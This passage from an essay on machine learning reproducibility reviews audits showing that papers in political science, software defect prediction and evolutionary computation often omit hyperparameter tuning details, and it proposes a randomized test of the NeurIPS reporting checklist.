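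Only 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied to the survey, and careful researchers may have been more willing to reply. Those who said they tuned the baselines may not have given them as many trials as the new method. The survey was also done too early to measure what the checklists achieved.

Reporting was no better in political science. *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models* (Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues, 2024) examined 64 papers published in three leading journals between 2016 and 2021. Only 13 reported both their hyperparameters and how they had tuned them. Another 15 gave the final values without the tuning, 2 described the tuning without the values, and 34 gave neither. The count covers only papers and appendices. Some authors may have put the details in their code, but reviewers rarely look there.

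Arnold and colleagues showed why reporting tuning matters by using models to predict from tweets whether people were reporting electoral violence. They scored the models by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For Venezuela, a neural network was the best of four models at default settings, with 0.319. Tuning raised a random forest from 0.237 to 0.479 and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 0.080 to 0.465. A researcher could have made either of these two models the winner by tuning only that one, and readers would not have known if the paper left out the tuning.

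More recent audits have also found gaps. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 randomly chosen papers on predicting which parts of a program contain faults. The auditors looked for nine kinds of problem and found 427 instances, with a median of four per paper and only one paper free of them. About 45% of the papers used formal statistical inference, and almost half gave too little information for others to reproduce them easily. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) reviews 168 papers on algorithms that imitate natural selection. Only 25 tuned their settings automatically. Nearly half reported statistical tests, but only 14% corrected for having run several, which deals with the problem of picking the best of many comparisons. Random seeds were among the details that authors most often left out.

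These counts show that the problem persists in fields that use machine learning. But they are weak evidence about whether checklists work, because most of the papers probably never had to pass one as detailed as the NeurIPS version. Kapoor and colleagues cite studies from other sciences in which checklists improved reporting. Better reporting would help even if researchers tuned as before, because readers could then decide how much to discount the results.

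Testing the NeurIPS checklist properly would require comparing papers with and without it, but NeurIPS introduced it for every author at once. Recht jokes that the organizers called it "experimental" without a control group. They could still create a control group for a new question. NeurIPS (2026) says in its handbook for authors and reviewers that its programme chairs already run randomized experiments on the review process. The chairs could ask a random half of authors how many trials they ran to get each method's best score, including the baseline's, and then see whether reviewers judged those papers differently and whether others could reproduce more of their results.
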